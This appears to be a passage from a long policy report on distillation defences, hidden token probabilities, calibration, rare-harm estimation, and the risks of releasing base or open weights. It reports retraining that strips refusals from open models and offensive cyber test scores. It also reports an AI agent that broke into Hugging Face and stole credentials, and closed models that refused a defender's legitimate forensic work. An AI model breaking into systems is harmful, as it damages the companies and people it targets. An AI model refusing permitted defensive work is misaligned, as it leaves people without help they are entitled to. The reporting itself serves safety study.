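If text is enough for distillation, a provider could try to change the text so that customers can still use it but student models learn less from it. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences of this kind, including one in which a second model paraphrases each reply. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how freely it rewrites. Paraphrasing is meant to stop the student from learning the teacher's exact habits of expression, but a paraphrase that keeps every step of a correct solution also keeps what the student needs to learn the method. The extra model call costs the provider money and delays replies.

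Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead rewrote the reasoning traces so that they were less useful for training but still coherent and led to the right answer. Simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces greatly reduced their value for training student models, and the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. But accuracy doesn't capture everything a customer might want from a trace, such as an honest record of how the model reached its answer.

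Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student picks up in training and the provider can detect in the student's output. They report reliable detection with almost no false alarms. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could help settle disputes like the ones between Anthropic and the Chinese companies. If a provider let an independent tester look for the watermark in a suspected copy, outsiders wouldn't have to rely on the provider's account of its own traffic.

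Another approach is to change only the replies sent to suspected copiers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a system that adds a prepared set of numbers to the model's activations when a detector flags a request, which alters the model's writing style. The system builds on earlier evidence that much of a student model's improvement in reasoning comes from imitating the style of its teacher's traces. The answers are meant to stay correct, but the paper acknowledges that any defence that alters text risks making it less natural.

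The US agencies also recommend selective changes. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), their suggestions include varying replies, limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style less consistent, and quietly switching suspected copiers to a weaker model.

Any detection mistakes would harm honest customers. If a provider had 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 customers would get altered or weaker answers without knowing why. A flagged researcher testing the model might publish results that don't reflect its normal behavior. If the provider openly refused requests instead, wrongly flagged customers could at least complain.

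Copiers can also adapt. The agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used Claude to clean and standardise the reasoning it had collected. A copier who rewrites everything in one style before training could undo a defence that works mainly through style. Defences that remove useful reasoning steps are harder to undo, but they also withhold those steps from honest readers.

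### Theft or ordinary practice?

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method and uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without authorisation. The US government makes a similar distinction. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation in the same week that he accused Moonshot of stealing from Fable.

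Critics reply that the American companies are applying a double standard. Computer Weekly points out that these companies have faced widespread accusations of training on other people's data without permission. If a developer may learn from a novelist's books without asking, it is hard to see why a competitor may not learn from answers it has paid for. One possible answer is that the competitor agreed not to, since Liu notes that most leading providers' terms of service forbid it, while the novelist's readers usually signed nothing. But that would make the copying a breach of contract, which is a narrower charge than theft.

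The Chinese ministry also says that many American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune reports that one American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi models, so using one doesn't require fake accounts or a way around regional restrictions.

The US agencies don't always keep this distinction clear. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Anthropic's most serious allegations involve stolen credit cards, stolen API keys, and customers' private data passed on without their knowledge. Those would be wrong even if every provider allowed distillation.

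Apart from the question of ownership, Anthropic argues that a student model is unlikely to acquire the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities, so copying could spread dangerous capabilities without the protections. A student learns mainly from the replies it sees, and a copier has little reason to collect refusals. But the copier can add its own safeguards afterwards, so whether a particular copy is dangerous depends on what its developer did next, which testers can check directly.

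## What do users and researchers lose when token probabilities are hidden?

Withholding token probabilities also affects people who aren't trying to copy the model. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' complaints and has staff check any label with a probability below 0.9. Without probabilities, the company can't tell whether the model gave the label "refund" a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. Researchers use token probabilities to estimate how often a model does something rare, to make test scores more precise, and to notice when a provider has changed a model. Substitutes exist for most of these uses, but they usually cost more, and some need API features that providers have also removed.

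### When a probability is a good measure of confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models' calibration in over 650 experiments. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated.

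The researchers attribute this calibration to pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, it could reduce its training error just by being less confident, and training tends to produce such easy improvements. This requires the model to be able to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

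Post-training often makes calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between replies was much less so. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models became most overconfident when training rewarded only correct answers, which gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, produced well-calibrated models. Developers can therefore post-train a model without making it overconfident by rewarding calibration.

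### Why reasoning makes the answer's probability less useful

A reasoning trace usually settles the answer in advance, so the model gives the answer's tokens very high probability even when the answer is wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in open-weight models that answer questions about images. The table compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on visual maths problems. The ordinary version got 64% of them right and the reasoning version 80%. The scores show how well each measure ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

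| Measure of confidence | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.77 |

In another test, the researchers took reasoning traces about everyday photographs, masked every mention of the final answer, and recalculated the answer's probability. The probability's ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.21. Much of the extra confidence therefore came from the model having already written the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, where models often named their choice while reasoning.

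The reasoning tokens' probabilities are more useful. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of maths problems. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, the average token probability over the whole response was better calibrated than the average over the answer alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 percentage points with the whole response and 17 with the answer alone. On a harder set, where the model was right only 35% of the time, the gaps were 46 and 62 points, so both measures were badly overconfident.

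Users can correct a model's overconfidence if they have some questions with known answers. If only 60% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, users can read 95% as 60%. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement. But each model needs its own correction. One learned from a Qwen model increased Llama's calibration error by 46 points on the same problems.

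### Asking for confidence, or asking again

A user without logprobs can ask the model how confident it is. Earlier research mostly favoured logprobs, because models' stated figures were too high and clustered on round numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that this has changed for models used to grade other texts. As the grading became more subjective, logprobs held up better than stated confidence with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

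Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident before, and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. When the models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, this prompt reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error to 4.4%, from 11.2% with a plainer request for a confidence score, but also lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. GPT-5.4's error fell from 12.7% to 9.1% with no loss of accuracy.

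The comparison with logprobs covers only four models from one company, because Claude and the newer Gemini models don't return them. The logprob method didn't ask for arguments on both sides, so some of stated confidence's advantage may come from the extra reasoning. But the plainer request for confidence also matched human graders better with each GPT generation, while the logprob method's results fluctuated. For judging tasks on recent models, stated confidence now looks like a reasonable substitute for logprobs.

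It has its own biases, though. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

The other substitute is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This worked best for the reasoning model in Welch and colleagues' maths test, because each new attempt can follow a different line of reasoning. But ten attempts produce ten times as many tokens to pay for, and can only show confidence in steps of 10 percentage points. Users of reasoning models therefore lose little when the answer's logprobs are hidden, since repeated answers are a better guide, but users of models that answer directly lose a useful measure of confidence that came with a single reply.

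### Finding rare behaviour

Suppose that a customer-service chatbot responds to a certain question with a one-token insult once in 10,000 times. If a million customers asked that question, about 100 would be insulted. A tester who can see only text has to keep asking. The chance of seeing the insult at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, so for a 95% chance the tester needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

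The tester would need about 30,000 attempts to see the insult once, and would still have only a rough idea of how common it is. Estimating its probability with a standard error of 10% would take about a million attempts. With the full list of token probabilities, the tester could send the question once and look up the insult's logprob, −9.21.

A tester who sees only the 20 most likely tokens may not find a rare insult among them. An insult with a probability of 0.0001 would be left off if 20 other tokens were each slightly more likely, even if their combined probability was just over 0.002. When an insult is missing from the list, the tester knows only that it is no more likely than the 20th token. If that token has a probability of 0.001, the insult could still appear as often as once in 1,000 replies. But if the 20th token has a probability of one in a million, the list rules out anything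 more frequent, which may be enough to show that the behaviour is rare enough to ignore.

Longer answers are harder to test because the same harmful content can take many forms. An answer with 20 places where any of three words would fit equally well would have about 3.5 billion versions. The tester can easily calculate the probability of any one version, but wants the total for all of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ran into this problem when they tested Anthropic's models for help with dangerous substances. They could get the probability of one specific harmful sentence by running the model once over the text, and did this for up to 100,000 prompts per substance. To estimate the probability of any reply with useful instructions, they had to generate at least 100 replies per prompt, so they cut the experiment to 10,000 prompts in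 total.

Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures that testing would miss. They used the prompts with the highest probability of a harmful reply to estimate how much higher that probability would be for the worst prompt in a larger set. When they predicted the risk for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An outsider could not repeat the main experiments through Anthropic's API, because it doesn't return token log probabilities.

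Token probabilities can also make sampling more efficient. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testing a single reply can miss. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token. It complied at least once with 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

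Researchers have estimated the probability of rare harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They altered the model's activations so that it complied more often, then corrected for the change. Suppose that the altered model gives 250 harmful replies out of 500, and each of those is 5,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a reply, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. This method requires the original model's probabilities for replies that the altered model wrote, so an API that returned logprobs only for the original model's own replies would not be enough.

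*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require token probabilities. It samples only from the original model, but stops at intervals and allocates more of the remaining samples to the partial replies that look most likely to become harmful. To use it, testers must be able to continue a partial reply, which prefilling allowed. Without prefilling or logprobs, testers using a commercial API are mostly limited to sending the same prompt repeatedly.

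### More precise test scores

A model's score on a test depends partly on which questions the test includes and partly on luck in sampling the answers. When a model answers without reasoning first, researchers can remove the sampling luck by giving it credit equal to the probability it assigns to the right answer. For example, if the model gives the correct letter on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7, it gets 0.7 points instead of 1 or 0.

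*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the benefit of using token probabilities on a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Using probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question cuts the variance per question by two-thirds, from 1/4 to 1/12. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9. Sampling ten answers to each question would reduce it to 1.0, but would require 10,000 answers instead of 1,000.

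Setting the temperature to 0 instead makes the model give the same answer every time, but it also makes scores vary more between questions. A question the model would get right 60% of the time now scores 1, and one it would get right 40% of the time scores 0. This raises the standard error in this example back to 1.6, and the test no longer measures how the model behaves at its normal temperature.

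Reading off the answer's probability doesn't work for models that reason before answering. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes a method that reduces the variance of estimates for longer outputs by using the probabilities at each step of a sampled text. The method doesn't help with every prompt, and it doesn't work with an API that returns only text.

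### Noticing that a model has changed

Developers who build on an API expect the model behind it to stay the same unless the provider announces a change. But a provider might switch to a compressed version to save money, update the system prompt, or accidentally introduce a fault. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

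*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very cheap check. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several readings from each of two periods and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models and compared it with two methods that use only text. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

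| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The detection scores for logprobs and for the algebra questions are close enough that the difference could be chance, but logprobs detected much smaller changes. They could reliably reveal the removal of about one in 1,000 of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could do so only when one in 16 was removed, and the comparison of replies only when half were.

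The researchers then checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record to check these against. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't respond. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes involved open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a hosting company will keep serving it in the same way. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider could evade it by recognising the test request and returning a stored response. It also requires logprobs, which 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a site that connects users to many providers, made available.

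*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method without that restriction. It looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near 0, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either token starts to produce only one. For most of the commercial models tested, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method detected changes about as well as methods that use logprobs, and it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

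This considerably weakens the argument that outsiders need logprobs to monitor a provider. But the user must be able to set a very low temperature, and Google has told developers to remove that setting for Gemini 4. If a provider withholds both logprobs and temperature, outsiders must use the more expensive methods.

### Repeating earlier studies

Studies of hosted models can become impossible to repeat within months. The experiments in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ended on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August, ten of the fifteen models originally named in the study were no longer available. The original outputs are still available, so other researchers can check the analysis, but they can't generate new data in the same way.

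Removing a feature can have the same effect even while the model is still running. When OpenAI restricted its `echo` option, researchers who had used it to score whole texts in one request had to find another method. Such removals also make it harder to compare generations of models. Hsiao could have compared stated confidence with logprobs on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and so could not test whether Google's models had changed in the same way as OpenAI's. Researchers can limit the damage by saving logprobs while they are available, so that others can try new measures of confidence on the old replies.

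### The case for restoring logprobs

The article on API restrictions that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum argues that providers should resume returning at least the top 20 logprobs for each token of the output, including the reasoning. Developers could then see where a model gave two options similar probabilities, which matters most in fields such as medicine and law. The article adds that even 20 is often too few for sorting texts into many categories. It suggests that companies could keep the ordinary API simple by offering these features through a separate, more advanced API.

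The article acknowledges that logprobs would also make distillation faster, a risk it says companies need to consider carefully. But it argues that secrecy has drawbacks too, because developers who can't get the information they need may move to open models.

Ma, Schell and colleagues found a better signal in the reasoning than in the answer, which supports the request to include the reasoning. But this is the hardest part of the request for providers to accept, because a list of the most likely tokens at every step would reveal most of the reasoning trace. People trying to copy the model want that trace more than the probabilities.

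Some of these benefits require less disclosure. A provider could calculate the average token probability over a hidden trace and return that single number without showing any of the text. Ma, Schell and colleagues tested this average only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so a provider would first have to check how well it works on a much larger one. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob method requires only the first token of a reply. A provider could return the top 20 logprobs for that token alone, which would also be enough for many sorting tasks and would give very little information to someone trying to copy the model.

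### Can researchers use open-weight models instead?

Much of the research described here already relies on open-weight models, which suit developing methods and explaining general effects, such as why reasoning raises the probability of a wrong answer. Welch and colleagues could mask parts of a trace and recalculate the probabilities because they had the weights.

However, results for one model may not apply to another. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts ranged from 18% for Olmo 3 7B to 99.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. A hospital couldn't use either figure to estimate how often the closed model it uses gives dangerous advice. Corrections for overconfidence don't transfer reliably between models either, and nobody can detect an unannounced change to a commercial service by testing a different model. To answer questions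 about a particular closed model, researchers need access to it or have to rely on its developer's measurements.

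## What changes when a base model or its weights are released?

A base model has only been pretrained, so nobody has trained it to refuse requests. A developer can let outsiders use one through an API or by publishing its weights. Some developers instead publish only the weights of the post-trained version. People call all three "openness", but they carry different risks.

| What the developer does | Has it trained the model to refuse harmful requests? | Can it monitor use and withdraw the model? |
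|---|---|---|
| Hosts a base model behind an API | No, but it can filter requests and replies | Yes |
| Publishes post-trained weights | Usually, but others can remove the refusals | No |
| Publishes base weights | No | No |

### Hosting a base model

A developer that hosts a base model keeps the controls it would lose by publishing the weights. It can also filter requests and replies, which doesn't depend on the model refusing anything. Filters designed for chat may work less well with a base model, though, because people can write a request as the opening of a document.

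A base model is poorly suited to most harmful uses because it hasn't had the training that makes current models good at long tasks. Someone planning a cyberattack would get more from a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse any. There is little public evidence on how much risk a hosted base version of a leading model would add.

Researchers who use a model through an API risk losing access if the developer withdraws it, as users of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 found. They can also run only the experiments that the API allows. They can sample replies and, if the API returns logprobs, measure probabilities, but they can't retrain the model or study its activations unless the developer offers that too.

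### What base weights add to post-trained weights

If a developer has already published a model's post-trained weights, publishing the base weights probably adds little risk of misuse. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and the post-trained version still has them. Its refusals offer little protection because further training can remove them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, after being trained not to refuse, refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. Many people now remove models' refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions without refusals.

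An attacker who could choose between a base model and its post-trained version would usually start from the post-trained one, because post-training is expensive and now teaches a model to reason and use tools as well as to behave. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, and assumed that this attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

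Releasing base weights could matter more if the developer had used post-training to suppress dangerous knowledge, because the base version would still have that knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an attacker wouldn't need the base weights to undo it.

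Competition may be a better reason to hold base weights back. A rival could use them to build its own assistant without paying for pretraining or having to undo the original developer's choices about how the model behaves.

### What researchers do with base models

A post-trained model's behaviour reflects both pretraining and post-training, and researchers need the base model as well as the post-trained one to tell which phase caused a given behaviour. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues had to test earlier versions of a Mistral model to link its poor calibration to preference training.

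Safety researchers similarly ask how deeply post-training changes a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A model can give the same reply whether its knowledge of a subject is suppressed or missing. Retraining can reveal the difference, because suppressed knowledge tends to come back faster than missing knowledge can be learned.

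For some questions, researchers also need control over the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know how leaving out certain documents would change a model, so they had to pretrain their own. They didn't turn these models into chatbots, because their tests only required answers to single questions. In one test they compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each possible answer, a comparison that most commercial APIs no longer make practical. They published filtered and unfiltered versions so others can compare models that differ mainly in their training data.

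Hosted access would be enough for some of this work, such as Nakkiran and colleagues' repeated sampling of answers. Retraining experiments need either the weights or an API that supports retraining.

Developers can also use base weights to build other models. A team that wants a model to continue clinical notes, for example, may prefer one that hasn't already learned to write like a chatbot. But many of the benefits people attribute to open weights don't require the base version. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and a model that no provider can change or retire, all of which post-trained weights also offer.

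### How dangerous could an attacker make an open model?

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They used OpenAI's best training methods to improve it at biology and hacking. Developers had usually tested whether their open models refused harmful requests, which is of limited use when anyone can retrain the model.

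For biology, OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to use a web browser, and gave it practice on specialist questions. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It scored above human experts on long written questions, but below them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

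The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. After training on 264 security puzzles, it scored only slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. On simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and stopping too soon.

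The test was demanding because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were basic. They also didn't retrain the other companies' open models, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead. The study is only indirect evidence about base weights, because the researchers started from the post-trained model and didn't try further pretraining.

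OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but not when it pretrained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. A model can evidently learn much the same biology from half as much text, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model may have to remove nearly all the text about it.

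### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

O'Brien and colleagues tried a much stricter filter. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data, although many were harmless. In a milder version, a second model reviewed flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the ones it classified as safe. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

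The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. Many of its questions are easy to guess (always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right), so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model was never shown the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and filtering didn't noticeably reduce their scores on unrelated subjects.

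The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps.

That attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and an attacker who could run it could easily run it for longer. The researchers think finding good training text would be the bigger obstacle. They note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

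Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. When the researchers included the summary of a relevant biology paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. An attacker who already had the right paper could read it without a model, so the model might not help them much.

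Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it works less well for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. Hacking skills may also be hard to filter out, because many of them rely on ordinary programming skill.

This research is especially relevant to base weights, because any protection in a base model has to come from pretraining. But the test models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts.

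### Marginal risk

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before releasing gpt-oss whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests.

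By the same reasoning, releasing a model's base weights adds little risk if its post-trained weights are already public. Releasing the most capable open model in the world could add much more.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss small increases that add up. Suppose that a model becomes seriously useful to attackers at a test score of 50, and the best open model scores 40. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, the fourth model scores 52, yet each developer could truthfully call its own marginal risk small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

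The result also depends on what a tester compares the new model with. A less capable open model could be more useful to an attacker than a closed model that may be better at hacking, because the attacker has to get past the closed model's safeguards and avoid being banned. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's performance on biology with that of a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a rough upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

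### What the open models of 2026 can do

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models at the time and with GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June.

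One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The four publicly released models that had finished the attack in earlier tests were all closed, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

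In another test, models had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did it in 20 on average.

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models, but ahead of any open model the institutes had tested. The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models over long attacks, but recorded no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges.

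The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one would be, since it had a planted route in and no active defenders. But the institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what an ordinary attacker could get from closed models and from Kimi K3 was therefore probably smaller than these scores suggest.

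In a separate study, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The new estimate was based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, before AISI tested Kimi K3. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

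Most public testing has focused on hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models. It added that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3 alarmed some American officials because it nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In response, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), on 24 July. Anthropic didn't sign, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to do so. OpenAI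 and Google joined within days, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models also carry risks, because these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing.

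They also argue that if attackers are using advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to find security weaknesses and respond. Hugging Face had described such a case eight days earlier.

### When closed models refused to help a defender

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved between several of its computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading closed models through their APIs. This meant sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

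Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had attributed the incident to several of its own models, one of them unreleased. Fortune also reported that the closed models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

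The case supports the letter because a defender needed help it couldn't get from closed models, and because the attack itself came from a closed developer's models. But it is a single case, described by a company whose business depends on open models. Providers could also solve part of the problem by giving approved investigators a version with fewer restrictions, though that wouldn't help a company that can't send its data to anyone else. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

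GLM-5.2 is a post-trained model, and a base model would probably have been much harder to use for this work. The letter doesn't discuss base models separately, and its security argument doesn't require developers to release them.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter. Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

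He worries most that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also worries that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open models may be riskier here because their developers lose control of them. He supports export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

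Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

Both sides could be right about different dangers. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and may be able to fix it within days. Developing a vaccine takes far longer, however good the defender's model is. A developer might therefore have good reason to publish a model that is strong at programming but not one equally strong at biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering suggests that developers may be able to separate the two abilities.

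### Critics of that position

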